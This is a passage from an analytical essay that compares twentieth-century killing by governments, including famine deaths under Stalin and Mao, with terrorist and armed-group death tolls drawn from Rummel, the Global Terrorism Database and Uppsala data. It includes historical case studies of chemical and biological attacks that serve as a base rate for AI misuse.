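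Unequal procurement is strong evidence that policy caused many of the Ukrainian deaths. It is weaker evidence about motive, because Ukrainians had also resisted collectivisation more. An earlier version of the study, *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, found the evidence consistent with a regime that targeted Ukrainians to control grain production rather than to exterminate them.

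### Degrees of responsibility

A government can be responsible for famine deaths to different degrees:

- **Starvation as a weapon:** it withholds food in order to kill people or make them submit.
- **Persistence:** it keeps to a policy for other reasons after learning that people are starving because of it.
- **Failure to relieve:** it does too little about a famine that it did not knowingly cause.

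Deaths from a policy whose effects nobody foresaw do not fit any of these until the government finds out.

Ellman disagrees with Davies and Wheatcroft about whether Stalin did more than persist with his policies. Ellman claims that by the winter of 1932–33 Stalin wanted the peasants he regarded as counter-revolutionaries and idlers dead, and used hunger to kill them. He concedes that these peasants may have been a very small proportion of the victims. He doesn't claim that Stalin planned the famine, and he accepts that two good harvests would have prevented it, except perhaps among Kazakh herders.

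No one has found an order to starve anybody, so Ellman relies on indirect evidence of intent. In a letter to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov in May 1933, Stalin accused the peasants of waging "a war by starvation" against the Soviet state. Ellman reads this as "accusation in a mirror", which means accusing enemies of what one is doing oneself. He also notes that Soviet leaders planned early in 1933 to deport about two million people, then cut the plan drastically. The police had put the cost at 1.4 billion roubles, and Ellman suggests that starvation was a cheaper way to get rid of the same kind of people.

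Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, replied that they had found no evidence, direct or indirect, of deliberate starvation. The government cut the grain collection plan for Ukraine's peasant farms from 5.83 to 3.77 million tons. It also reduced grain exports from 4.8 million tons in 1931/32 to 1.8 million the next year, and issued at least 35 secret decisions in early 1933 that sent small amounts of food to the countryside. In their reports, the secret police even criticised local officials for seizing the peasants' food, which would be strange if Stalin had wanted to starve them. Davies and Wheatcroft do blame Stalin for a "crime of omission", since he did not try to get grain from abroad, partly because that would have exposed the failure of collectivisation. They also quote a 2003 letter from Conquest, whom many had regarded as the main advocate of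 the deliberate-famine view. Conquest wrote that Stalin had not inflicted the famine on purpose, but could have prevented it and put other Soviet interests first.

In *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* (2007), Ellman shifted much of the argument to the meaning of intent. He said that Davies and Wheatcroft counted an action as intentional starvation only if killing peasants was its sole aim. Under a British ruling from 1985, a jury may infer that a defendant intended a death if it was a natural consequence of the act and the defendant foresaw it. Exporting grain during a famine meets that test if Stalin knew that people would starve as a result, and so does the January 1933 order that stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus. Officials caught 225,000 people within two months and sent 87% home. Ellman thinks the order may have caused 150,000 deaths, and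 that refusing foreign aid and imports caused about 1.5 million.

Ellman's argument from the Sholokhov letter is weak. Stalin often blamed others for things he had done, but he also blamed them for plain failures, and he wrote the letter when the famine was at its peak. The link with the deportations rests mostly on timing. The ban on leaving is much harder for Davies and Wheatcroft to explain as an omission, because it kept starving people in the places with the least food. Even so, a government might issue such an order to keep refugees out of hungry towns. Kuromiya (2008), in *The Soviet Famine of 1932–1933 Reconsidered*, concluded that there was not enough evidence that Stalin caused the famine in order to kill millions, or that it was an ethnic genocide. Kulʹchytsʹkyi (2015), a Ukrainian historian, distinguishes a general Soviet famine that the leadership did not want from the far deadlier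 famines in particular regions, including Ukraine.

Ellman hoped that a statistical model could divide the deaths by motive. Davies and Wheatcroft thought this impossible, because even when historians can trace a decision to refuse grain to a region, they can't tell from it why Stalin made it. He might have wanted the peasants to die, feared for the towns, or wrongly believed that the peasants were hiding food. His motive matters less for a count like Rummel's, which includes deaths from reckless disregard for life, than for a charge of murder. Such a count would include the deaths that Stalin foresaw and allowed under either side's account of the famine.

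### How the state total changes

The corrected total of 140 million from Rummel's data includes the Soviet famine. It counts 9 million victims of Stalin, which must include famine deaths because recorded executions and deaths in camps and exile come to a little over 3 million. Removing 5.7 million famine deaths leaves about 134 million. The table then adds the three famines by degree of responsibility, using 30 million deaths for China and 2.1 million for Bengal.

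| Famine deaths included | Deaths added (millions) | State total (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None from these famines | | 134 |
| Starvation as a weapon | 3.5 (Soviet) | 138 |
| Persistence | 32 (2 Soviet, 30 Chinese) | 170 |
| Failure to relieve | 2 (Bengal) | 172 |

The 3.5 million is a generous upper estimate because it counts as deliberate all the deaths that Markevich and colleagues attribute to anti-Ukrainian bias, which are 77% of the Soviet famine deaths outside Kazakhstan. Davies and Wheatcroft would count none of these deaths as deliberate and would move them to persistence, which would leave the final total unchanged. Readers who think that British wartime policy caused much of the Bengal famine, and that officials knowingly kept to it, might also put the Bengal deaths under persistence.

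China accounts for most of the difference. Counting all 30 million deaths as persistence assumes that the leadership knew early on that people were starving, a point on which Rummel changed his mind in 2005. If the news reached Beijing late, some of the deaths don't belong in the table. The uncertainty about how many people died is just as large. The final total falls to about 159 million with Coale's estimate for China and rises to 187 million with Dikötter's.

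Including the three famines can raise the estimated number of people killed by governments above 100 million. If Rummel's remaining figures are twice the true numbers, the total is 67 million without the famines and about 105 million with them.

Counting failures to relieve famine as killing could add many more deaths than the Bengal famine alone. Meng and colleagues estimate that famines killed about 70 million people in the twentieth century. Blaming governments for all of those deaths would bring the total to roughly 200 million, minus any other famine deaths Rummel had already counted. That would greatly stretch the meaning of "killed", because it would treat a poor government that ran out of food the same as one that exported it.

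### Indirect deaths caused by non-state groups

If the count for governments includes deaths from hunger and disease, the count for non-state groups should too, using the same degrees of responsibility. An armed group can use starvation as a weapon just as a government can, as the Rapid Support Forces did when they besieged El Fasher in Sudan.

The same rule changes the death tolls of terrorist attacks fairly little. Rescue workers who later died of illnesses from the dust at the World Trade Center belong in the toll of September 11. But even if indirect deaths made that toll ten times larger, it would be about 30,000, or roughly 1% of the deaths in Bengal at the higher estimates. The wars that followed the attacks killed far more people, but those deaths also depended on decisions by governments. Attributing them to the attackers as well as to governments would count some of them twice.

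The very large indirect death tolls came from control over food. More than 60% of the century's famine deaths occurred in centrally planned economies, according to Meng and colleagues. In China the state owned the harvest, banned private stores of grain and stopped peasants from leaving. A terrorist cell cannot do this. A rebel army that holds enough territory might be able to, but Rummel would then have counted it as a government.

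## Records of terrorist attacks and of groups that sought mass death

Rummel's count of government killing covers the whole twentieth century, but no count of terrorist killing does. The two main terrorism databases begin in 1968 and 1970, around when satellite links made it practical to follow attacks worldwide through the news. Comparing their totals with Rummel's therefore compares about thirty years of terrorism with a hundred years of state killing. Researchers also used different rules for the two kinds of count.

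### How researchers record attacks

The older database began as a chronology of international terrorism kept by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT) in Oklahoma City later extended it, and the combined version is known as RAND-MIPT. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) summarises its definition of terrorism as any violent act intended to create fear for political purposes. Each entry is an attack on one target in one city on one day, so September 11 appears as three events.

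The second database, the *Global Terrorism Database (GTD)*, comes from START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, and holds more than 200,000 cases from 1970 to 2020. LaFree and Dugan's *Introducing the Global Terrorism Database* traces the GTD back to files that Pinkerton, a private security firm, kept from 1970 to 1997 to warn companies about risks abroad. The files for 1993 disappeared in an office move. Pinkerton's staff preferred to include too much, since a client moving to Colombia would want to know about any violence there. Nearly 53% of their incidents were attacks on property that hurt nobody.

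The GTD is much larger than RAND's data mainly because Pinkerton recorded domestic attacks from the beginning. Until 1998, RAND systematically covered only international attacks, in which people from one country attacked targets in another. LaFree and Dugan point out that two of the most notable attacks of the 1990s, the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and the Oklahoma City bombing, had no known foreign involvement.

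When START extended the GTD beyond 1997, its researchers tightened the rules. An attack has to be intentional, it has to involve violence or the threat of violence, and the attackers must not have stable control of a territory that they govern. It also has to pass at least two of these three tests:

- The attackers have a political, economic, religious or social goal.
- They mean to intimidate or influence people other than the immediate victims.
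- The attack falls outside what the laws of war permit.

Since two are enough, an ambush of soldiers can count as terrorism. Killing by governments never can, even when critics call it state terrorism.

LaFree described in Diplomatic Courier in 2016 how the staff find incidents. They start with about 2 million news articles a day. Software selects those containing words such as "attack", "bomb" and "blast", then removes near-duplicates and articles that look irrelevant. About 25 researchers read through the remaining 15,000 to 20,000 articles a month. The word "terror" was not a reliable search term, because journalists often use it to explain that an incident was not terrorism.

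Neither database includes attacks that no journalist reported. Pinkerton recorded a single terrorist incident in North Korea in 27 years, which LaFree and Dugan find hard to believe. Foiled and failed attacks are also easy to miss. These gaps probably affect the number of incidents more than the number of deaths, since journalists are more likely to report a massacre than minor property damage, but a massacre in a remote village in the 1970s could well have gone unreported.

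News reports often disagree about how many people died. Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023) explains that GTD researchers usually take the most recent reliable figure. If several reports are equally recent, they take the figure that most of them give, and if there is no majority they normally take the lowest. Rummel let unsupported high claims raise his middle estimates. The GTD's preference for low figures and Rummel's use of high ones exaggerate the gap between the death tolls of terrorists and governments. But the GTD also counts attackers who died, while Rummel left out armed rebels who died fighting, and this difference makes the gap look smaller.

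### How many people terrorists have killed

According to the data company Knoema, the Global Terrorism Database records more than 310,000 deaths from 1970 to 2014, about 170,000 of them since 2000. That leaves roughly 140,000 for 1970–1999. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) gives over 44,000 deaths for 2014, the peak year, and 20,309 for 2019. If annual deaths fell by the same amount each year in between, terrorism killed about 150,000 people from 2015 to 2019.

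| Years | Deaths in the GTD | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1999 (without 1993) | about 140,000 | 4,800 |
| 2000–2014 | about 170,000 | 11,300 |
| 2015–2019 | about 150,000 | 30,000 |

The total for the fifty years is about 460,000. Some of the increase may come from better news coverage and automated searching, in which case the early figures are too low.

Deaths from terrorism vary widely from year to year. LaFree's article reports that they rose from 3,329 in 2000 to 32,658 in 2014. START's later figure for 2014 is more than 11,000 higher, which may be partly because it includes attackers who died.

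RAND-MIPT has a far smaller total. Clauset and colleagues found 9,101 deadly events in it from 1968 to June 2006, with an average of 4.35 deaths each, or about 39,600 in all. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses a version that runs to 2007 and has 13,274 deadly events. Unless RAND added many older attacks in the meantime, nearly a third of the deadly events in those forty years happened in the last eighteen months, when the war in Iraq was at its worst.

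Researchers disagree about whether killings in such a war belong in a count of terrorism. The *Human Security Brief 2007* argued that without the Iraqi figures, deaths from terrorism had fallen by about 40%. LaFree stood by his numbers in a reply that Newswise published.

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) gives the newest annual figure, 5,582 deaths in 2025, down from 7,714 in 2024. The index now uses TerrorismTracker, a separate commercial database that begins in 2007. The highest yearly figure in that database is 10,882, in 2015, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026). The GTD has more deaths than this for 2019, even excluding attackers, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that deaths from terrorism fell by almost three-quarters between 2019 and 2025. Adding six more years at the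 most recent annual rate in either database brings the total since 1970 to between about 490,000 and 580,000 deaths.

These are some of the deadliest attacks of the period:

| Attack | People killed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, United States, 2001 | 3,000 |
| Islamic State's murder of captured cadets near Tikrit, Iraq, 2014 | 1,500 |
| Hamas-led attack on Israel, October 2023 | 1,200 |
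| Arson at the Cinema Rex, Abadan, Iran, 1978 | over 400 |
| Bombing of Air India Flight 182, 1985 | 330 |
| Easter bombings, Sri Lanka, 2019 | over 250 |

September 11 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack in RAND-MIPT up to 2007. Islamic State later carried out five of the twenty deadliest attacks between 1970 and 2014, according to *Evolution of Global Terrorism* (LaFree and Dugan, 2018). But more than half of the attacks in the GTD up to 2007 killed nobody, and only about 1.5% killed more than 25 people.

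### Insurgent armies and lone attackers

Most of the recorded deaths come from organisations that were fighting wars. In 2019 the Taliban's attacks accounted for 7,531 deaths, or 37% of the world total, though many of the dead were Taliban fighters. Boko Haram, Islamic State, the Houthis and al-Shabaab accounted for another 25%. All five groups had held territory at some point, and the Houthis ran Yemen's capital. Earlier decades look similar. In the Global Terrorism Database's figures up to 2006, the two deadliest organisations were Shining Path in Peru and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, both insurgent armies.

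The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes 70% of terrorism deaths in 2025 to Islamic State, al-Shabaab, the Pakistani Taliban and JNIM, a jihadist group in the Sahel. Only 1% of terrorism deaths that year occurred in countries without an armed conflict. Al-Shabaab advanced to within 50 kilometres of Somalia's capital during the year.

Rummel's rules would make the non-state toll much smaller than it is in the databases. He counted rebels who hold territory as governments, which could move the five deadliest groups of 2019, and 62% of that year's terrorist deaths, to the government side. He also excluded combat deaths, which would lower the toll further, since about half of the twenty deadliest attacks of 2025 were assaults on military targets. In Burkina Faso that year, terrorists killed 643 soldiers and police officers and 157 civilians.

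Lone attackers kill very few people by comparison. START attributes 98 deaths in 2019, excluding attackers, to individuals with no known link to a group, or 0.7% of all victims. The true share could be somewhat higher because nobody identified the perpetrators of a third of attacks. In Western countries, lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal attacks over the past five years, but all terrorism in the West killed only 57 people in 2025.

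Small cells can do more damage than lone attackers. Eight suicide bombers carried out the Easter attacks in Sri Lanka, and nineteen hijackers carried out the September 11 attacks. But the hijackers were not a small cell acting alone, because al-Qaeda planned the attacks from Afghanistan, where the Taliban government sheltered the group.

AI misuse could involve anyone from one person with a computer to an insurgent army, and the relevant base rate depends on which. Terrorists acting alone have historically killed perhaps one or two hundred people a year worldwide. A figure of several thousand deaths a year mostly reflects attacks by insurgent armies.

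### The yearly ratio to state killing

Governments killed about 290 times as many people a year as terrorists did, based on Rummel's corrected total of 140 million deaths over a century and the GTD's 140,000 for 1970–1999. The averages are 1.4 million deaths a year for governments and 4,800 for terrorists, using the 29 years of GTD data. The totals themselves differ by a factor of a thousand, but Rummel's covers a much longer period.

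Even the yearly averages cover different periods. The GTD begins in 1970, after Stalin, Hitler and the worst of Mao's rule, so a fairer comparison would use state killings from 1970–1999. Rummel's data include 2.0 million deaths in Cambodia and 1.5 million in Pakistan, nearly all in the 1970s, and extending his count from 1987 to 1999 added about 5 million. These total 8.5 million, or about 280,000 a year.

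| Comparison | Governments | Terrorists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals, 1900–1999 and 1970–1999 | 140 million | 140,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Yearly averages for the same periods | 1.4 million | 4,800 | 290 to 1 |
| Yearly averages, both for 1970–1999 | 280,000 | 4,800 | 60 to 1 |

The last ratio is rough. It omits killings by China, the Soviet Union, Ethiopia, Guatemala and others between 1970 and 1987, and including them would raise it. If Rummel's figures for Cambodia, Pakistan and the later years are twice the true numbers, the ratio drops to about 30 to 1. Using the 172 million total that includes the three famines would raise the first two ratios by about a fifth.

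The choice between 290 and 60 depends on whether regimes like Stalin's and Mao's could plausibly return. Someone who thinks they could should use the average for the whole century, which includes their victims. Someone who thinks the conditions that produced them have gone should prefer the lower ratio, and should also note that terrorism killed about 16,000 people a year in 2000–2019, more than three times the earlier rate. On any of these comparisons governments killed far more people, but a factor of 60 leaves much less room for error than a factor of 1,000. At 60 to 1, an attack that killed 8 million people once in thirty years would bring the two sides about level. (How likely attacks far larger than any in the record are is a separate statistical question.)

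### Attackers who used chemical or biological weapons

Such an attack would probably need a weapon that terrorists have hardly ever used. Of nearly 83,000 attacks in the GTD from 1970 to 2007, 213 involved chemical agents, 26 biological agents and 15 radiological material, about 0.3% in total. Many of these were minor, such as letters containing rat poison. The group is so small and mixed that looking at the best-known cases individually is more useful than taking averages.

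**Aum Shinrikyo** was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the world was about to end in a war that only his followers would survive. In 1990 he and 24 others ran for parliament and all lost. Afterward, the group became more violent in its hostility to the outside world. Aum had around 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia, assets of hundreds of millions of dollars, and some science graduates.

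Between 1990 and 1995, Aum tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but no one is known to have died as a result. Its nerve gas attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and fourteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where thousands more were injured. Each count includes a victim who died many years later. Courts held Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, responsible for 27 deaths in all, including those of critics and members murdered by ordinary means.

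Aum killed few people for a group with so much money and so few scruples, partly because its scientists were mostly young and had little practical experience of weapons. Asahara gave out important jobs based on loyalty, so people had good reason to hide their failures from him. The group also kept switching weapons. It couldn't ask outside experts for help without giving itself away, and secrecy became harder still after a newspaper reported in January 1995 that investigators had found nerve gas residue near its compound. Aum then destroyed much of what it had. It prepared the subway attack in a few days, hoping to disrupt police raids that it knew were coming.

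The public was also unlucky. Aum had legal status as a religious organisation, and the police were slow to investigate it even though neighbours had complained and a lawyer working against it had disappeared. Today, a group that behaved as oddly as Aum might not be able to act for five years before police stopped it.

**The Rajneeshees**, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, had built a commune of several thousand people in rural Oregon and were fighting the county over land use. In 1984 a few of their leaders deliberately caused an outbreak of food poisoning in a nearby town, as a trial run for a plan to keep other residents from voting in a county election. At least 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

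The commune's own clinic, money and staff with some medical training were enough for this purpose. The plotters gave up the larger plan before the election. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The truth came out only a year later, when the leadership split and Rajneesh publicly accused his former secretary. The plot failed politically, but for reasons that had little to do with skill. Since the plotters were trying to make people ill, the absence of deaths isn't evidence that they were unable to kill.

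**The anthrax letters** went to American news organisations and two senators in September and October 2001. They infected 22 people and killed five, including two postal workers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from, so some doubt remains about the FBI's conclusion.

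Investigators suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme on which he had spent much of his career. Someone with that motive would want to cause alarm but would not need to kill many people. Some of the letters included advice to take an antibiotic. If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of training, access to a government laboratory and no colleagues who could betray him. He had the advantages that Aum lacked, but perhaps not its wish to kill a great many people.

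### Deaths from state biological weapons programmes

Japan's Unit 731 killed far more people with biological weapons than all of these attackers combined. The army doctor Shiro Ishii led the unit, which operated in occupied Manchuria from the 1930s until 1945 with a staff of thousands. It killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Japanese forces also spread disease in Chinese towns and villages, and estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because plague and cholera were already present in wartime China, which makes deliberate outbreaks hard to separate from natural ones, just as famine deaths are hard to separate from normal ones.

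Unit 731 had advantages that Aum lacked, including trained specialists, a large budget, a steady supply of victims and no police to fear. Its weapons were still hard to control, and an attack in 1942 reportedly killed more than a thousand Japanese soldiers. After the war, the American authorities gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in exchange for their data.

The Soviet Union later built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax accidentally escaped from one of the programme's military plants, in Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The accident killed more than twice as many people as Aum's nerve gas and the anthrax letters combined.

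The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and the anthrax letters are both hard to classify in a count that separates governments from private attackers. The leak was an accident at a government weapons laboratory. Rummel's definition might include it as reckless disregard for life, but such an accident is a different danger from a government that murders its citizens. The letters were a private crime, although if the FBI identified the right man, a government had trained the attacker and supplied the anthrax.

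Biological weapons account for a tiny share of deaths from state killing. Even 300,000 deaths in China would be about 0.2% of the corrected total of 140 million. Stalin and Mao did not need unusual weapons, because they controlled the food supply, the police and the army. A small group controls none of these, so a weapon that kills many people without them would increase its ability to kill much more than a dictator's.

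### What so few cases can show

Of the three attackers, only Aum clearly wanted a very large death toll. Al-Qaeda can be added, since it killed about 3,000 people in a day and had begun work on biological weapons in Afghanistan before the American invasion interrupted it. Two such groups in about fifty years is one every 25 years. With only two cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about one every 200 years to one every 7 years if such groups appear at random. The rate also depends on which groups are counted. Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria and could reasonably count as a third.

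The databases also omit some people who intended to kill on a large scale. Someone who wants to kill thousands but gives up while planning leaves no attack to record, and the police may arrest others for unrelated offenses. The databases are therefore better evidence of how often people attempt mass killing than of how often they want to.

There is even less evidence about capability. Neither Aum nor al-Qaeda managed to kill large numbers with a biological weapon. If each independently had the same chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that both would fail is (1 − *p*)², which is above 5% for any *p* below about 78%. Two failures therefore can't rule out, at the usual 5% significance level, that such groups would succeed more often than not. Aum's repeated attempts add little evidence, because the same people made the same kinds of mistake each time.

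The reasons for failure are more informative than the number of failures. Another group might avoid some of Aum's problems, such as Asahara's habit of promoting loyal followers. Other problems look more general, since any secret group will find it hard to recruit specialists, test its work and get honest criticism. Unit 731 also had difficulties despite its far greater resources, which suggests that the task itself is hard, although its scientists were working with the knowledge of the 1930s and 1940s.

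The cases give some support to both explanations of the low non-state death toll. Aum had the intention and the money but not enough skill, while the FBI's suspect had the skill but apparently no wish to kill thousands. If mass killing requires both intention and skill, and the same people rarely have both, the toll will stay low as long as the skill is scarce. The historical rate can't show how much the toll would rise if the skill became common.

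## Datasets that count states and armed groups by one rule

The 60-to-1 ratio of state to terrorist killing compares two very different kinds of record. Rummel applied assumed death rates to whole camp systems, so his totals include a Soviet prisoner who died of typhus even if nobody reported the death. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) records single incidents from the news, so it has no entry for prisoners whom rebels let die of typhus. It also leaves out governments, so nobody can use it to count both sides.

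A fairer comparison applies one definition to both governments and armed groups. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research team at Uppsala University in Sweden, does this for every year since 1989. By its count, governments have killed roughly three times as many civilians as armed groups have, but if the Rwandan genocide of 1994 is excluded, armed groups have killed more.

### Uppsala's definition

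UCDP's dataset on *one-sided violence* includes any government or formally organised group that uses armed force against civilians and kills at least 25 of them in a calendar year (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook*). The government is whoever controls the capital. A group is formally organised if it has announced a name, so the dataset excludes lone attackers with no group. Any weapon counts, including sticks, fire or water.

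UCDP's coders give a low, a best and a high estimate for each incident and add them up by year. If they cannot tell which of two conflicting reports is more reliable, they normally use the lower figure as the best estimate. This practice is close to the GTD's and far from Rummel's.

UCDP applies the same rule to states and armed groups, but most of what it excludes is killing by governments. It leaves out extrajudicial killings in custody, which it defines as killings by a state of people held in a prison or another government facility. Taken literally, this would exclude most of the people the Nazis murdered at Auschwitz. In the period the data cover, it excludes the thousands of people the Syrian government hanged at Saydnaya prison. UCDP also leaves out deaths from hunger and disease.

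UCDP counts civilians who die in fighting between armed forces as battle deaths. In *Conflict Trends*, a summary of UCDP data for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Rustad (2026) names the bombardment of Gaza among the main causes of violent death in 2025, but most of those deaths count as battle deaths. Rummel would have counted civilians who died in indiscriminate bombing as victims of democide. Rebels also shell towns, but few have an air force, so this difference in counting probably affects the totals for states more.

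News coverage creates a further bias. Eck and Hultman (2016), in *Trends in One-sided Violence by Non-state Actors*, warn that reports are scarcer where a regime persecutes journalists and where travel outside the cities is dangerous. Persecution of journalists hides killings by repressive governments, and dangerous travel probably hides killings by rebels. They also point out that open countries can look worse than they are. One dataset based on human rights reports gave Sweden and Guatemala the same score for torture and ill-treatment in 1983, when Guatemala's army was massacring villagers. Coverage has also improved over time, so any increase in recorded killings since 1989 may be partly due to better reporting.

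### Deaths by governments and by armed groups since 1989

Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024, since updated with the latest Uppsala figures) puts all deaths in armed conflict from 1989 to 2025 at about 4.2 million. One-sided violence accounts for around 1.3 million of them.

Eck and Hultman report that non-state groups killed an average of 6,598 civilians a year from 1989 to 2014, or about 172,000 in all. Rustad's figures imply another 70,600 for 2025. If groups also killed at that average rate from 2015 to 2024, they killed about 310,000 of the 1.3 million, and governments killed about 990,000.

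Rwanda has had about 800,000 conflict deaths of all kinds since 1989, most of them in the genocide. Subtracting them all from the government total removes slightly too many, since some of the dead were soldiers and some were killed by rebels.

| Civilians killed in one-sided violence, 1989–2025 | Governments | Armed groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 990,000 | 310,000 | 3.2 to 1 |
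| Without Rwanda | 190,000 | 310,000 | 0.6 to 1 |

These are estimates, and the second row is less certain because it is the difference between two large rounded numbers. If armed groups killed twice as many people a year in 2015–2024 as the calculation assumes, the government toll without Rwanda falls to about 125,000. The government and armed-group tolls would be equal only if the estimate were off by more than 60,000 deaths in the other direction.

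The one published figure available for comparison is close to the estimate above. *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* (Chae 2025) cites Uppsala data for 976,843 civilians killed by governments up to 2022. It also gives 528,995 killed by rebels. The two figures add up to more than the whole Uppsala total, and the rebel figure is about twice what Eck and Hultman's average would suggest, so it is probably too high. Even if it were correct, governments would have killed more civilians than rebels did, though fewer than twice as many.

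Eck and Hultman (2007) described much the same pattern when they introduced the data in *One-Sided Violence Against Civilians in War*, which examined civil wars from 1989 to 2004. They found that rebels were more violent on the whole, while governments killed relatively few civilians except in the few years with mass killings. They also found that autocratic governments killed more civilians than other governments did, and that rebels killed more in democracies.

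Moving from Rummel and the GTD to Uppsala thus cuts the ratio of government to armed-group killings from 60:1 to about 3:1. Nearly all of the change comes from the government count, which falls from roughly 280,000 a year using Rummel's figures to about 27,000 under Uppsala's rule. The armed-group count rises from the GTD's 4,800 a year for 1970–1999 to Uppsala's figure of about 8,400 civilians a year.

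Part of that tenfold drop comes from the period covered, since Uppsala's data begin after the Khmer Rouge and the war in Bangladesh. But the counting rule matters at least as much. Rummel added about 5 million deaths for 1988–1999, five times what Uppsala attributes to governments in a period three times as long. Rummel may have overestimated, and Uppsala may have missed killings that no reporter heard about. The rest of the gap must be deaths that Uppsala excludes on principle, such as those in prisons and camps and from deliberate hunger. Readers who think these deaths are what makes a tyrannical state dangerous have good reason to prefer Rummel's definition, even though his numbers are less reliable.

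### El Fasher and the figures for 2025

The newest release, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), records about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, more than five times the 2024 figure and the most since 1994. Governments killed almost 5,900 of these people, according to Rustad, and armed groups killed the other 92%. A record 55 governments and groups passed the threshold of 25 deaths.

Most of the victims died in El Fasher, a city in Sudan's Darfur region. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force, have been fighting Sudan's army for control of the country since April 2023. They besieged El Fasher for 18 months, built earth walls around it to starve the people inside, and captured it in late October 2025. The United Nations found that they killed more than 6,000 people in about three days (Associated Press, *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack*, 2026),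 and a UN mission concluded that the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide. Amnesty International believes the RSF's campaign to take the city involved crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing.

Estimates of the full toll are much higher than 6,000, but they disagree. allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026), an analysis by Paola Vesco and four other conflict researchers, compares the main ones:

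| Source | What it counts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Humanitarian Research Lab | El Fasher, late October to December 2025 | at least 60,000 |
| UCDP, best estimate | El Fasher, 2025 | 60,000 |
| UCDP, high estimate | El Fasher, 2025 | 75,000 |
| ACLED | Political violence in all of Sudan, 2025 | about 19,000 |

The figure for all of Sudan from ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, is less than a third of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's (UCDP) figure for the city of El Fasher alone. Two of ACLED's rules explain much of the gap. First, ACLED counts a death only if it can link it to a specific incident, while UCDP also accepts a total for a longer period or a wider area and enters it as a single "summary" event. This makes a large difference in a place like El Fasher, where communications were down and fighters killed people in many small groups on dates that nobody recorded. Second,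 when sources conflict, ACLED takes the most conservative figure. It describes its count for Sudan as a minimum.

ACLED's number is therefore best treated as a minimum. Uppsala's figure of 60,000 is a better guess at the true toll, but it comes directly from the Yale team, which worked from satellite images and survivors' reports, so the first two rows of the table rest on the same estimate. Reports from Sudanese media, aid groups and UN agencies broadly support it. Uppsala also keeps a much lower "low" estimate to show how uncertain the number is.

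Vesco and her colleagues tried to measure this uncertainty by surveying UCDP's coders and using the answers to build a model that turns a single figure into a range of plausible ones. They think there could have been as many as 100,000 direct deaths in Sudan in 2025. This isn't an independent check, because the model relies on the judgement of the same coders, and Magnus Öberg, one of Vesco's colleagues on the study, also co-writes Uppsala's annual release.

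Armed groups killed more people than governments did in 2025 by either count, though the size of the gap differs. If all of the 19,000 deaths in ACLED's count were civilians killed by the RSF in El Fasher, armed groups would still have killed nearly 30,000 people that year, about five times as many as governments did.

The most prominent case of killing by a state in 2025 was Tanzania's crackdown on protests after an election, which Rustad singles out as a reason for the rise in killings by governments. Even if every death that Uppsala attributes to a government that year had happened in Tanzania, the toll would be a tenth of El Fasher's. Uppsala's series stops at the end of 2025, so it does not cover Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026. For the Iranian protests that began in September 2022, Uppsala records hundreds of deaths, most of them civilian.

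Deaths in crackdowns are also hard to classify. UCDP counts only unarmed people as civilians, and *Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) introduced a separate Uppsala category for protests in which loosely organised civilians violently challenge a state. Some of the people a government shoots in the street may therefore not count as victims of one-sided violence, depending on what the protesters were doing.

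Governments killed 5,900 of the 16,500 civilians killed outside El Fasher in 2025, a little over a third. ACLED attributes a similar share of that year's violence against civilians to state forces, 35%, up from 20% in 2020. ACLED's figure appears to count incidents rather than deaths and uses different definitions, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### Mass violence since 1800

The Uppsala series does not cover the worst regimes of the twentieth century. A dataset covering a longer period accompanies *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, in which Althaus and co-authors argue that fanatical ideologies caused most of history's great atrocities. They list 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and sort the deaths by the type of regime responsible. The events killed 266 million people in all, and the ten largest account for 68% of these deaths.

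| Type of regime | Deaths (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian | 153 | 60% |
| Authoritarian | 76 | 30% |
| Democratic | under 8 | under 3% |
| Non-governmental | roughly 18 to 25 | 7–10% |

The percentages imply a total of about 255 million, and the last row is that total minus the other rows. By these figures, governments killed about ten times as many people as non-state groups did.

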